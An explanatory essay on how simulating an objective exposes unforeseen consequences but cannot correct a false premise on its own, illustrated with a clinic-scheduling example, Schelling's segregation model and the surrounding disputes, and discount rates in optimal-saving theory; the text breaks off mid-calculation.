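# What simulating an objective can and cannot reveal about its flaws

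## How a simulated objective works and what can be wrong with it

A computer simulation is a program that works out, usually step by step, how a system would behave if certain assumptions about it were true. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began using simulations just after the Second World War, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026), the method has since spread to economics, sociology, epidemiology and medicine. Designers can also use a simulation to try out an objective, which is the quantity or rule they want a policy or system to maximise or follow. For example, a transport department might want to cut average journey times, or a video service might want its customers to watch for longer. Before adopting such an objective, designers can build a small artificial world, let a program pursue the objective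 inside it, and see what happens to the simulated people.

Simulating an objective is attractive mainly because mistakes in an artificial world hurt nobody. But the objective's designers also wrote that world. They decided how its people behave and what counts as good for them, and if they were wrong about either, the error carries into the results. Roughly, simulation is very good at revealing consequences that the designers never worked out, but it cannot, without outside help, correct a false assumption that is consistent with the rest of the program.

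### Simon's question

Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996, first published in 1969) how a simulation could teach anyone something new. He agreed with the sceptics' usual remarks that a simulation is no better than its assumptions and that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, but he thought people could learn from simulations anyway.

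Simon's first reason is that people are bad at working out what follows from what they believe. Someone may hold correct premises (assumptions written into the simulator or the objective) and have no idea what they imply. In Simon's example, physicists know the equations that govern the air at any one spot, but so many variables interact from complicated starting conditions that predicting the weather takes a computer. The forecast contains nothing beyond the equations and the starting measurements, but the forecaster still learns something from it. An implication is a result that follows from the premises, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

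Simon's other reason applies to systems that nobody understands very well. A simulation only has to include the parts of a system's inner structure that matter for the few properties under study. Scientists knew a great deal about how matter behaves before they had a theory of molecules, and an engineer can often work from a material's strength without caring whether it is wood or iron. Some human organisations can be simplified in the same way. An economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often predict how it will change its prices after a new sales tax, even with almost no knowledge of how its managers reach decisions. Much of the simulation of social life relies on this kind of simplification. In Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, for example, simulated residents follow one simple rule about their neighbours.

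Each reason depends on a condition. The weather forecast is good because the equations are correct, and the prediction about prices is good if profit really drives the firm. Simon remembered from his childhood that during the Great Depression his father kept a large coloured chart, drawn up by an engineer named Dahlberg, that showed the economy as a system of pipes with different fluids for money and goods. Anyone could trace the effects of an economic measure through the pipes, "provided the theory was right", as Simon adds. After the war the economist A. W. Phillips built a working hydraulic machine of this kind, the Moniac, based on the better theory of John Maynard Keynes. Simon thought it useful for teaching, but said economists could learn nothing from it that they could not get from a simple mathematical version of Keynes's theory. The machine showed what followed from the theory,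 but testing the theory itself required evidence from the economy.

### A clinic that counts visits

An error in a simulated objective can be in its goal, its behavioural premises, its value premises or its code. The goal might be to do as much good for patients as possible. Behavioural premises are about what people do, such as when they move house, what they click on or whether they turn up. Value premises are about what is good for people or how to weigh their interests against one another. The code may not implement the premises correctly.

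Suppose a clinic has 480 minutes of a doctor's time each day and wants a program to choose the length of its appointments. The goal is to maximise the total benefit to patients. The behavioural premises are that patients fill every slot, arrive on time and leave on time. The value premise is that every visit produces one unit of benefit. The designers gave this premise little thought and used the number of visits because the clinic already recorded it. Suppose also that a five-minute visit actually produces 0.1 units of benefit and a twenty-minute visit produces 0.8.

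| Length of visit | Visits per day | Simulated total | True benefit per visit | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96 | 96 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| 20 minutes | 24 | 24 | 0.8 | 19.2 |

The program recommends five-minute visits, with a score four times as high. In truth they do half as much good.

If each visit lasts *m* minutes and brings a benefit *b*, the total benefit over a 480-minute day is 480 × *b* / *m*. The designers fixed *b* at 1 for every length of visit, so the total is 480 / *m*, which rises as *m* falls. The recommendation to shorten visits therefore follows directly from the value premise.

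No run of the program can reveal the mistake. Suppose that in one town patients mostly want repeat prescriptions, and a five-minute visit does them as much good as a long one. In another town, the true benefits are 0.1 for a five-minute visit and 0.8 for a long one. The program prints 96 and 24 in both towns, so a manager can't tell from the printout which town she lives in.

She could rerun the program with other values for *b*, a practice called sensitivity analysis. This would show that the recommendation depends on a single ratio, how much a long visit is worth relative to a short one, and that long visits come out ahead once that ratio exceeds 4. She would then know what to find out, but the program has no information about whether the ratio is 1, as the designers assumed, or 8, as it is in the second town. Somebody has to look at patients to learn that.

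Or somebody has to show the doctor tomorrow's timetable, with 96 names on it. She is likely to object at once, because she knows how little she can find out about a new chest pain in five minutes. Her objection is an independent check, meaning a measurement or considered judgement that does not come from the simulator's own premises. The simulation helped by turning "one visit, one unit" into a timetable, which a doctor can judge. Few people would object to that rule on a planning form, where it looks like harmless bookkeeping.

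The flaw gets easier to notice as the program optimizes the objective harder. If the designers set no lower limit on visit length, the program recommends one-minute visits and 480 patients a day, which anyone could reject without medical training. But if the clinic only ever uses the program to compare a full day of 24 long visits with a day on which four patients cancel, the flaw stays hidden. The simulated totals are 24 and 20 and the true totals are 19.2 and 16, so the false premise gives the right ranking. A long record of sensible recommendations like this would be very weak evidence that a visit is worth one unit.

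### The argument in steps

The clinic is a single invented case, but the reasoning behind it is general:

1. The premises, the starting values and the code together fix the output of a run.
2. If the code is correct, the output is an implication of the premises and starting values.
3. An implication counts against the premises only if it conflicts with them or with another of their implications, or if it conflicts with an independent check.
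4. A premise can be false without conflicting with anything else in the program.
5. So simulation alone cannot correct a premise that is false but consistent with the rest.

The third step is ordinary logic. If several premises together imply a result and the result is false, at least one of the premises is false. There are only two ways to learn that the result is false. One is from the premises themselves. Suppose the clinic's designers had also written down that shortening every visit never increases the total benefit. A run in which the total climbs from 24 to 96 would then show that the two rules contradict each other. The designers would know, without consulting any patients, that one of the rules had to be dropped, but not which one. The other way is from something outside the program.

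This kind of reasoning is useful because people often hold firmer views about consequences than about first principles. Simon quotes Bertrand Russell making this point even about mathematics. Russell held that the best reason to accept a set of axioms is that ordinary mathematics follows from them, since ordinary mathematics is more certain than the axioms. The same is often true of value premises. Plenty of people have a settled opinion about being sent home after five minutes, though hardly any have one on how many units a visit is worth.

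The designers might try to build the check into the program by adding a simulated doctor who complains when visits become too short. Her complaints would depend on how many minutes count as "too short", which is one more premise. If that number came from a survey of real doctors, the survey would be the independent check and the simulated doctor would only apply its result. If the designers guessed the number, her complaints would reflect their own assumptions and provide no independent check.

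An independent check can be wrong. The doctor may dislike the timetable because it would exhaust her, or she may be mistaken about how much her patients gain from a longer talk. When an implication of the objective conflicts with a judgement, one of them needs revising, and it takes further evidence to tell which.

### Argument or experiment

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether a simulation is a kind of reasoning or a kind of experiment, a question very close to step 1. If it is reasoning, its output can contain nothing beyond its premises, but as an experiment it could perhaps produce new evidence, and that limit would not hold.

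Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, defends the first view. He works through a simulated pendulum, a piece of gum that hangs from a ceiling while something pushes it at regular intervals. The program begins with an angle φ₀ and an angular velocity V₀ and then moves forward in small steps of time, Δt, by two rules:

φⱼ = φⱼ₋₁ + Δt × Vⱼ₋₁

Vⱼ = Vⱼ₋₁ + Δt × f(φⱼ₋₁, Vⱼ₋₁, tⱼ₋₁)

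Here f is the total angular acceleration from gravity, friction and the pushes. The two starting values and the two rules are the premises of an argument, and the list of later angles and velocities is its conclusion. A person could derive the same list on paper. The run therefore shows only that if the premises hold, the conclusion holds. In the clinic example, it shows that *if* every visit brings one unit of benefit and patients fill every slot, then five-minute visits do more good. That conditional is true, but the manager mistakenly concludes that five-minute visits do more good regardless of whether those conditions hold.

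Beisbart supplies most of the qualifications this view needs. Computers round numbers off, so the conclusion holds only approximately. A machine that adds ten billion to one ten-billionth, for example, may return ten billion. Beisbart also leaves out simulations that draw random numbers, but this seems harmless here, since we can treat the numbers drawn as further inputs, and the same program with the same draws will give the same output. More importantly, scientists may be unaware of some premises in their own program. The clinic's simulator allows no time between patients, and quite possibly nobody decided that it should. Step 1 is true only if "premises" includes such unnoticed assumptions.

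Running a simulation resembles running an experiment in that a researcher changes a setting, waits to see what happens, and is often surprised. Norton and Suppe (2001) wrote that simulation modelling is "just another form of experimentation". Beisbart (2017) quotes this claim in *Are computer simulations experiments?* in order to dispute it. Wendy Parker, a philosopher who works on climate models, has pointed out that a computer is a physical object and that the person who runs a simulation intervenes on it. Margaret Morrison argues that much of what physicists call experiment consists of adjusting parameters and comparing values after the measurements are in, and that simulation consists of much the same.

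Beisbart replies that to experiment on something, a person must intervene on it and observe that same thing, in order to learn how it reacts. The clinic's manager intervenes on a computer, but she neither intervenes on nor observes any patients. Beisbart proposes instead that a simulation can model a possible experiment, which would explain why running a simulation feels so much like doing an experiment.

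His opening example is more useful here than the definition. A cosmologist simulates the growth of galaxies from tiny unevennesses in the early universe. The result disagrees with what she knows about the universe, so she concludes that one of her assumptions about the starting conditions was wrong, changes it and runs the program again. As with the doctor and the timetable, the evidence against the assumption came from outside the simulation, in this case from what astronomers had learned about the actual universe through telescopes.

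In *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, Arnold (2011) gives a historical case of the opposite kind, where the outside knowledge did not yet exist. Thomas Young's double-slit experiment gave evidence that light is a wave, when the rival theory held that it consists of particles. No simulation could have replaced the experiment. A program based on the wave theory would have produced wave patterns and one based on the particle theory would not, so each side could have taken its own simulation as support.

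Eric Winsberg, a philosopher of simulation, thinks this picture overstates the role of theory. He argues that a simulation's results also depend on approximations, parameter settings, programming tricks and the hardware, so they are not already contained in the theory. Arnold answers that the results are contained in the theory together with all those further assumptions, because there is nowhere else for them to come from. That answer seems right for step 1, but it means that the list of premises is very long and includes many that nobody has examined.

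The limit applies whether or not running a program counts as an experiment. If it does, it is an experiment on a computer, and a conclusion about patients still requires an argument that the computer resembles them in the ways that matter. Defenders of the experimental view accept this, but argue in part that simulations are no worse off than ordinary experiments, whose results also have to be extended from the laboratory to the world outside. That may be true for the motion of planets, where physicists have an excellent theory to put into the program. Arnold observes that simulations succeed best where such theories exist, as in quantum chemistry, and that the social sciences have to do without them. Most objectives for policies and AI systems are about people, so simulations of them are likely to lack such theories too.

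Calculating and measuring can be hard to tell apart. The software of a magnetic resonance scanner performs computations that look much like simulation, but Arnold classes the scan as a measurement because the signals come from the same body that the picture shows, and different signals would give a different picture. A clinic could likewise add measurement to its simulation by feeding its patients' recovery records into the program every evening. The program could then correct its figure for the benefit of a short visit, because the records would provide an independent check.

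### Learning something new, and being surprised

Even if a simulation returns only what went into it, its users can still learn about the world. One reason, given by Simon, is that nobody sees all the implications of their own beliefs. Parker adds that the user may lack evidence that is already built into the model. Suppose the clinic's program came from a firm that had timed thousands of real appointments. The manager has never seen those timings, so by running the program she may learn a fact about real patients, based on the firm's measurements, that she had no other way of knowing. She can also inherit the firm's errors. If the firm counted each visit as one unit of benefit, she adopts that assumption too, and she is less able than the firm to notice the mistake.

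Philosophers disagree about whether simulations can surprise researchers in the way experiments do. Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argued that experiments can confound a researcher in a way that simulations cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emily Parke disagreed because researchers are often surprised by their simulations, both because they cannot compute everything in their heads and because they did not always write the whole program. Adrian Currie then amended Morgan's position, defining surprise by the progress in knowledge it brings rather than by the researcher's feelings. He also distinguishes the surprise that comes from bringing theory into contact with the world, which experiments provide, from the surprise that comes from combining different parts of what people already know, which simulations can also provide.

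Currie's distinction is useful when the clinic manager is surprised by the figure of 96. She may never have done the division. If so, the program has corrected her arithmetic, and her surprise is no evidence against its premises. But if she expected a lower figure because she remembers how long her own last appointment took, her surprise rests on something outside the program, and she should take it seriously. Both kinds of surprise feel the same, so it helps to ask where the expectation came from before trusting or rejecting the output.

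Simulated objectives are better compared to thought experiments than to experiments. A thought experiment is an imagined case that someone reasons through to see what a set of ideas commits them to. In *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) discussed artificial life, a field in which researchers simulate populations of evolving creatures. They proposed that a simulation can serve the same purpose as a thought experiment, except that its consequences follow from its premises in a way that is not obvious. This kind of opacity has since become a topic of its own among philosophers. Beisbart (2021) traces their interest to Paul Humphreys, who argued that the relation between a simulation's inputs and outputs is opaque roughly because nobody can know all the steps in between.

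Moral philosophers have long tested principles by imagining what would happen if people followed them, so it is natural to compare simulating an objective to running a thought experiment. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, argue that philosophers should use simulations for many of the same reasons they use thought experiments, and that simulations are better for some purposes. El Skaf and Stuart (2025), in *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments*, report a more guarded view, on which the two can sometimes serve the same purpose without giving the same grounds for belief.

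Opacity is one reason the grounds might differ. In a short thought experiment like the clinic, which has one interesting premise and one line of arithmetic, a reader who dislikes the conclusion can usually identify the premise responsible. When the results of a simulated city with a hundred thousand residents look wrong, many settings could be responsible, and Beisbart notes that there are often too many details one might change to make an unwelcome result go away. The designers may well change the wrong one. If the clinic's manager responds to the doctor's complaint by forbidding visits shorter than ten minutes, the timetable looks more humane, but every visit still counts as one unit, so the program will recommend exactly ten minutes.

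### Verification and validation

Engineers and climate scientists distinguish verification from validation when they check simulations. Verification is checking whether the program correctly computes what follows from its stated premises, and validation is checking whether those premises, or the results, match the world closely enough for the simulation's purpose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits verification further, into checking that the code carries out the intended procedure and checking that the procedure comes close to the true solution of the equations. Programmers compare the output with cases that have been solved exactly, and they make the time steps smaller to see whether the answer stops changing. At the clinic, verification takes a minute, since anyone can divide 480 by 20 and see that a program that prints 19 instead of 24 has a bug. Catching bugs matters because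 a bug can make a good objective look bad or a bad one look good. But verification doesn't test the premises, so the program that prints 96 and 24 passes even if its premises are wrong.

People usually validate a simulator by comparing its output with observed data, but this can easily mislead designers of objectives. Suppose the manager visits a clinic that already runs on five-minute appointments and finds that it sees 95 or 96 patients on most days, almost exactly as predicted. This validates the behavioural premises, since patients do fill the slots and leave on time. It doesn't test the value premise, because the head count would have matched just as well if the short visits did no good. She may still become more confident in the program as a whole.

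Parker has complained that much evaluation of simulations merely compares their output with some data. She would rather ask whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis were false, a question she takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's work on severe tests. In the clinic example, the hypothesis is that short visits do more good than long ones. The program would have printed exactly the same numbers if that were false, so by this standard the result is no evidence for the hypothesis, however well the head count matched.

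Naomi Oreskes and colleagues warned in 1994 that "validity" is a property of logical arguments, and that using the word for a model may encourage too much confidence in it. Winsberg doubts that checking the equations can be neatly separated from checking that the program solves them. Modellers sometimes choose their equations partly so that one calculation error cancels another, and then nobody can establish separately that the equations are right and that the program solves them. The distinction is still worth keeping for a simulated objective, mainly because it shows how much work can go into a simulator without anyone testing whether what it maximises is good for people.

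To test that, the clinic would have to follow up its patients after both kinds of visit to see how they fared. Such a study could replace the assumed figure for a visit with something nearer to 0.1 and 0.8, but it would not settle everything in the value premise. In twenty minutes, the doctor can make one careful diagnosis or give a few words of reassurance to four anxious people, and no follow-up study can determine how much the one should count against the other. Simon held that an "ought" can never be reduced to an "is". If he was right, the clinic has to use its judgement here, and the program can only produce the timetable for each weighting the clinic might choose.

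## Schelling's model of residential segregation

Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation needs only a few more premises than the clinic's timetable, which followed from its premises in one line of arithmetic, but hardly anyone could guess the model's outcome without working through the moves. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked how far individual choices about neighbours could divide a population if nobody organised the division. He mostly had black and white Americans in mind, though he noted that the analysis would fit any two recognisable groups, such as officers and enlisted men. He moved all the pieces by hand in what was an early agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules and a pattern for the whole group results.

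### Schelling's rules

In the simplest version, 35 stars and 35 zeros represent people of two kinds, lined up in random order. Each person's neighbours are the four nearest people on either side, and each person wants at least half of them to be of their own kind. Working from left to right, each discontented person moves to the nearest point between two others that meets this demand. Anyone who has become discontented in the meantime then gets a turn. In Schelling's first example, 26 of the 70 people were discontented at the start. After two rounds everyone was content, and the line had formed six solid blocks of about twelve. Nobody had asked for more than half, but 81.5% of neighbours were now of the same kind, and 30 people had no neighbour of the other kind.

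The better-known version uses a board of 13 by 16 squares, with 138 residents scattered at random and about a third of the squares empty. Its rules are:

1. A resident's neighbourhood is the eight squares that touch its own, or fewer at the edge of the board.
2. A resident is content if at least half of its neighbours belong to its own group. Empty squares do not count.
3. A discontented resident moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content.
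4. The moves continue until nobody wants to move.

At the start, zeros made up 53% of the average zero's neighbours, stars made up 46% of the average star's, and 43 residents were discontented. By the end of one run, those shares had risen to five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of residents with no neighbour from the other group had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling started from the same board but moved the residents in a different order, the two groups separated even further.

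Schelling also varied what residents wanted of their neighbours, which amounts to a sensitivity analysis. When residents wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1 at the end. When they wanted half, the ratio was more than 4 to 1. In another run, they wanted three neighbours of their own group and did not care how many of the other group lived nearby. Even so, just over 75% of neighbours were alike at the end, because residents who gather with their own group also leave the other group behind.

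### Five moves on a small board

A board of 15 squares is enough to show why sorting leads to more sorting. It has six X households, eight O households and one empty square, marked with a dot. Each household wants at least half of its neighbours to be of its own type.

```
       Start         After 1 move     After 5 moves
      a  b  c          a  b  c           a  b  c
 1    X  .  O          X  X  O           X  X  X
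 2    X  X  O          X  X  O           X  X  X
 3    X  X  O          X  X  O           .  O  O
 4    X  O  O          .  O  O           O  O  O
 5    O  O  O          O  O  O           O  O  O
```

At the start, only the X at a4 is discontented, because just two of its five neighbours are X. It moves to the empty square at b1, where three of its five neighbours are X.

The move improved one household's position but made three others discontented. The X at b3 had four like neighbours out of eight, exactly enough, and now has three out of seven because the household left. At the other end of the board, where the household arrived, the O at c1 has gone from one like neighbour out of two to one out of three, and the O at c2 from two out of four to two out of five.

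If the O at c1 now takes the empty square at a4, the X at b3 can move to c1, the O at c2 to b3, and the X at a3 to c2. Then everyone is content. The board began with 11 pairs of neighbours from different groups and ends with five. No mover had a preference for fewer mixed pairs, and each moved based only on its own count, not anyone else's.

### Segregation among people who want to mix

Schelling's residents don't want segregation, but they don't mind it either. A resident whose neighbours are all of its own type is content. Segregation might seem to depend on this indifference, in which case people who actively liked mixed neighbourhoods would stay mixed.

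In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* (2003), Pancs and Vriend tested this on a board of 25 squares with ten residents in each group. Residents liked an even mix best, liked a neighbourhood less the more their own group dominated it, and liked being outnumbered least of all. At each step, a randomly chosen resident moved to the best place available. The board ended completely segregated in 98% of 1,000 runs, compared with 91% when residents had Schelling's original preferences.

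Once the evenly mixed places run out, a resident must choose between a place where its own group is a large majority and one where it is a small minority, and it picks the majority. Pancs and Vriend confirmed that this bias was responsible for the segregation by removing it, so that residents valued living among 70% of their own group exactly as much as living among 30%. The small board then ended up somewhat more clustered than a random one but far from fully divided, and a board of 10,000 squares hardly changed.

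On a ring, however, the residents segregate even without any bias. Pancs and Vriend put ten Xs and ten Os in a circle, gave each four neighbours on either side, and let movers squeeze in between others, as in Schelling's line. If the two groups alternate, everyone has the ideal mix, and 17 other arrangements also satisfy everyone. All 1,000 runs ended instead with one solid block of Xs and one of Os.

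In that state only the four residents at the two borders have an even mix. When an X from deep inside its block gets a turn, it moves in at a border and gets an even mix. But it pushes the X that was there one place inwards, where five of its eight neighbours are also Xs. That resident will move to a border when its turn comes. The residents keep moving to better places, but never more than four of the twenty are satisfied at once.

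The moving rule also explains how a well-mixed ring becomes segregated. A resident chooses at random among equally good places, even if it already lives in an ideal one. These moves change the neighbours' surroundings, and eventually four Xs happen to end up next to four Os. The border between them offers a perfect mix, so it attracts other residents and the blocks can grow. Pancs and Vriend proved that complete segregation is the only long-run outcome on such a ring, as long as the groups are equal in size and larger than the number of neighbours on one side. But if satisfied residents stayed where they were, an alternating ring would never change. Whether we can learn anything about real households from this proof depends partly on whether people leave homes that already suit them perfectly.

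### A dispute about the shape of preferences

In Schelling's model, people are content in any neighbourhood where at least half the residents belong to their own group, and the exact share makes no other difference to them. Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, suspected that this threshold produced the model's segregation. They simulated a city of 250,000 dwellings and compared threshold preferences with gradual ones, under which each additional neighbour from one's own group makes a place slightly more attractive. They measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete separation. Threshold preferences produced high segregation, while gradual ones left the index at about 0.1. Preferences estimated from surveys also produced far less segregation than Schelling's rule. Bruch and Mare concluded that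 high segregation requires thresholds, and that preferences alone might not explain segregation in American cities.

Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, could not reproduce the results. They had different programmers write the model in two different languages, and the two versions agreed with each other but not with Bruch and Mare. In all these versions, a household chooses home *j* with the probability

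P(*j*) = e^(β·F(xⱼ)) / Σₖ e^(β·F(xₖ))

where xⱼ is the share of its own group around home *j*, F turns that share into a degree of attractiveness, and the sum runs over all available homes. The number β sets how strongly preference outweighs chance. At β = 0 people choose at random, and at very high β they always take the best place. Bruch and Mare's main comparison used β = 1, which leaves a lot to chance. If half the vacancies are above a household's threshold and half below, it picks one of the worse ones 27% of the time.

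A stripped-down city with two neighbourhoods shows how much depends on β. Suppose each group starts entirely in its own neighbourhood, and let *m* be the share of a group that still lives there. With gradual preferences, the share in the next period is

*m*′ = e^(β·m) / (e^(β·m) + e^(β·(1−m)))

With β = 1, *m* falls from 1 to 0.73, 0.61 and 0.56, and continues towards an even mix at 0.5. With β = 3, it falls to 0.95, then 0.94, and settles at 0.93. Van de Rijt and colleagues showed that the neighbourhoods always mix when β is below 2 and stay divided when it is above 2.

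Part of the disagreement came from a coding error. Bruch and Mare had reported that gradual preferences produced little segregation even when they raised β as high as 55. In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), they acknowledged a mistake in their code. The corrected program produced high segregation from gradual preferences once β was large enough. It also did so from the preferences that Detroit residents had expressed in a survey, which overturned their original article's most important claim about real cities. This was a failure of verification, which other researchers could catch by writing the program again, without knowing anything about Detroit.

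Van de Rijt and colleagues found that at high β, gradual preferences segregate a city more than thresholds do. Bruch and Mare replied that the million-step runs were too short. When they ran the model for 20 million steps, the gradual version segregated sooner, but the threshold version was steadily catching up.

The rest of the dispute was about how strong people's preferences are. Both sides agree that when preferences are weak compared with chance, a city that would segregate under threshold preferences can mix under gradual ones. With gradual preferences, a few people who move by chance into an area dominated by the other group make it slightly more attractive to others from their own group, whereas with a threshold they usually make no difference. In the surveys that Bruch and Mare used, a neighbourhood's estimated attractiveness to white respondents rises by about 11.5 as their own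 group's share goes from zero to 100%. In the gradual model with β = 1, it rises by 1. On that evidence, the mixing result describes a population with much weaker preferences than the people surveyed.

The two teams also disagreed about what the chance element represents. Van de Rijt and colleagues say that a household with β = 1 chooses homes almost at random. They argue that a household that had stayed in a less preferred area for a lasting reason, such as a nearby job, would not choose at random again at its next turn. Bruch and Mare use chance to represent everything the model doesn't measure, including air quality, distance to the beach and differences in taste. The objection about lasting reasons seems logically right to me, since the formula makes a new random draw each time, but how much those reasons affect real housing choices is a factual question.

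Bruch and Mare also disagreed with Van de Rijt and colleagues about what it means to prefer diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues simulated people who wanted mixed neighbourhoods and responded to every small change, and found that they segregated when their preferences were strong. Bruch and Mare objected that these simulated people were fully satisfied only in neighbourhoods split exactly 50-50 and otherwise leaned towards their own group, so a single new arrival could spoil a perfect neighbourhood. Black respondents in Detroit were much more flexible, with at least 85% willing to live in neighbourhoods anywhere from 29% to 86% white. When Bruch and Mare gave both simulated groups these preferences, the index of dissimilarity stayed at about 0.1. Only evidence about real people can show which preferences are more realistic.

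### What the model leaves out of real cities

Surveys in Detroit supply some of that evidence. Interviewers showed people drawings of 15 houses, with the respondent's own in the middle, and asked whether they would move to such a neighbourhood. According to Bruch and Mare, about half of white respondents in 1976 would move to a neighbourhood that was 21% black, but only 16% would move to one that was 57% black. By 1992 that 16% had risen to about 28%. Almost all black respondents favoured neighbourhoods where neither group dominated. People's answers about drawings may differ from what they do when they actually move.

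Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, used a survey in which Los Angeles residents filled in an ideal neighbourhood around their own home. Among black respondents, 60% gave at least three of the eight nearest homes to their own group, as did 66% of Hispanic, 72% of white and 75% of Asian respondents. Clark and Fossett then simulated a city with three groups of nearly equal size, whose households also cared about the quality of their housing and the income of their neighbours. Segregation stayed low when households wanted at least 20% of their neighbours to be from their own group, but became high when they wanted 40%, which is closer to the survey answers. A neighbourhood with the same mix as the whole city is about a third of each group, which is enough for households that want 20% but not for those that want 40%.

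By the same arithmetic, a city can be divided even if its minority wants evenly mixed neighbourhoods. Suppose 20 of every 100 households are black and all of them live in neighbourhoods that are half black and half white. Then 20 white households live in those neighbourhoods, and the other 60 have no black neighbours.

Schelling's model does not establish how American cities became segregated. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls it extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of American racial segregation. On this objection, the causes were deed covenants that barred black buyers, discrimination by lenders and estate agents, and intimidation and attacks against black families who moved into white areas. The model includes none of these barriers, and its residents can move to any empty square that suits them.

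Schelling deliberately set aside organised discrimination, legal or illegal, and the sorting of rich from poor. He acknowledged that individual choice might be only the third most important cause of segregation, after those two. He also warned that people's motives usually cannot be inferred from the pattern they produce. Dorn (2008) adds in *Price and Prejudice* that the model leaves out house prices and people's expectations about how a neighbourhood will change.

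The model is therefore very weak evidence about what caused segregation historically. It would produce the same divided board even if covenants and mobs had caused all the segregation in the actual city. It is better evidence against the claim that segregation would soon disappear if discrimination ended. Clark and Fossett make this argument, and they point to prosperous black suburbs that grew while middle-class black families were gaining more choice about where to live. They do not deny that discrimination matters. They also note that removing one cause from a simulation can have a large effect when it is the only cause present, but usually has a small one when several others remain. A simulated estimate of how much segregation is due to preferences therefore depends on which other causes the modeller included.

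### A planner who wants to satisfy everyone

Suppose a city planner aims to satisfy every household's preference about its neighbours. On Schelling's board, 95 of the 138 residents are content at the start and all of them are at the end, so the segregated board fully meets her objective. If she is disturbed by the map, her reaction is an independent check on the objective, because it shows that she cares about something besides contentment with neighbours. Schelling pointed out that a line of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone, so her objective scores the mixed line and the divided one equally.

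She can see from the ring, without outside evidence, that free choice fails by the standard of her own objective. Everyone could have the ideal mix, but only four out of twenty households do when each chooses for itself. Teaching people to value integration would not help, since these residents already prefer it to everything else. Pancs and Vriend also conclude that simply rewarding moves that increase mixing, or taxing those that reduce it, would not work.

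The planner cannot learn from these runs why households prefer the neighbours they do. Clark and Fossett list several possible reasons for preferring neighbours from one's own group, including a shared culture, practical convenience and the expectation that other groups will be hostile. They observe that the reason makes no difference to the simulated pattern, but it should matter a great deal to the planner. The model counts a black family as satisfied even if it stays out of a white district because it fears attack, and she would have to talk to the family to find out that it wanted safety.

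Schelling's board also represents nothing about a household's life except who its neighbours are. In Clark and Fossett's simulated city, the poorer groups became concentrated in high-poverty areas near the centre. Clark and Fossett note that real residents of such areas face more crime. A household there could have the neighbours it wanted and still be badly off.

Finally, the planner has to decide whether every preference should count. Some white respondents in Detroit did not want any black neighbours. Her objective gives that preference the same weight as a black family's wish to live on a mixed street, and rerunning the simulation cannot show whether it should.

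## Discount rates tested by the saving they imply

When a country invests more, it consumes less now and its descendants can consume more later. To work out how much it should invest, economists write an objective that adds up the well-being of all generations, and choose how much weight to give each one. Few people have a settled opinion about these weights, but most would object if their government asked them to live on a fortieth of their income and invest the rest.

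In *On the concept of optimal economic growth* (1965), Tjalling Koopmans advised economists to find out what an ethical principle leads to before they commit themselves to it. Koopmans, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975, first presented the paper at a Vatican study week in October 1963, according to Spear and Young's *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*. Some economists at the time wanted to leave the balance between generations to people's own decisions about saving. Others, including Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928, thought it wrong to give later generations less weight than earlier ones.

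Koopmans found the problem too complicated and unfamiliar to settle in advance. In what he called "logical experiments", he combined each of several versions of the objective with a very simple model of production and population growth, and calculated which growth path would score highest. In 1975 he still held that economists should discuss such criteria "preferably after trying out their implications" (quoted in *Measuring Sustainable Development Goals Performance*, 2022). He added that the final choice belongs to a society's institutions, laws and customs.

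Philosophers call the end point of this kind of testing reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the method for rules of inference in the 1950s. People drop a rule if it permits an inference they cannot accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person reaches equilibrium when her principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together. When they clash, she may revise either. Economists faced this choice when they found that a standard theory of taxation implied a tax on tall people.

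### Deriving the saving share

The economists in this debate mostly reduce the ethics of saving to two numbers. The pure time discount rate, *d*, is the yearly rate at which the objective marks down well-being merely because it comes later. At *d* = 2%, the well-being of people 35 years from now counts half as much as that of people today. Inequality aversion, *e*, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as its recipient gets richer. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar for the richer one counts 1/2^*e* as much, which is half at *e* = 1 and an eighth at *e* = 3. The objective is to maximise the sum of U(Cₜ)/(1 + *d*)^*t* over all years *t*, where Cₜ is consumption in year *t* and

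U(C) = C^(1−*e*)/(1 − *e*), or the logarithm of C when *e* = 1.

Suppose a country's output each year is a fixed fraction *r* of its wealth, and that nothing except saving makes its wealth grow. The best share of output to save follows in five steps:

1. If the country saves a share *s* of its output, its wealth grows at the rate *s* × *r*. Consumption then grows at the same rate, *g* = *s r*.
2. Each unit of consumption that people give up this year provides 1 + *r* units next year.
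3. The objective values an extra unit next year at only 1/((1 + *d*)(1 + *g*)^*e*) of an extra unit this year, because it comes later and because people will be richer by then.
4. On the best plan, shifting one more unit from this year to next brings no gain and no loss, so 1 + *r* = (1 + *d*)(1 + *g*)^*e*. For small rates this is very nearly *r* = *d* + *e g*.
5. So *g* = (*r* − *d*)/*e*, and since *g* = *s r*, the best saving share is *s* = (*r* − *d*)/(*e r*).

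With a return of 4%, *d* = 0.1% and *e* = 1, the share is (4 − 0.1)/(1 × 4), or 97.5%. Higher values of *e* bring it down quickly:

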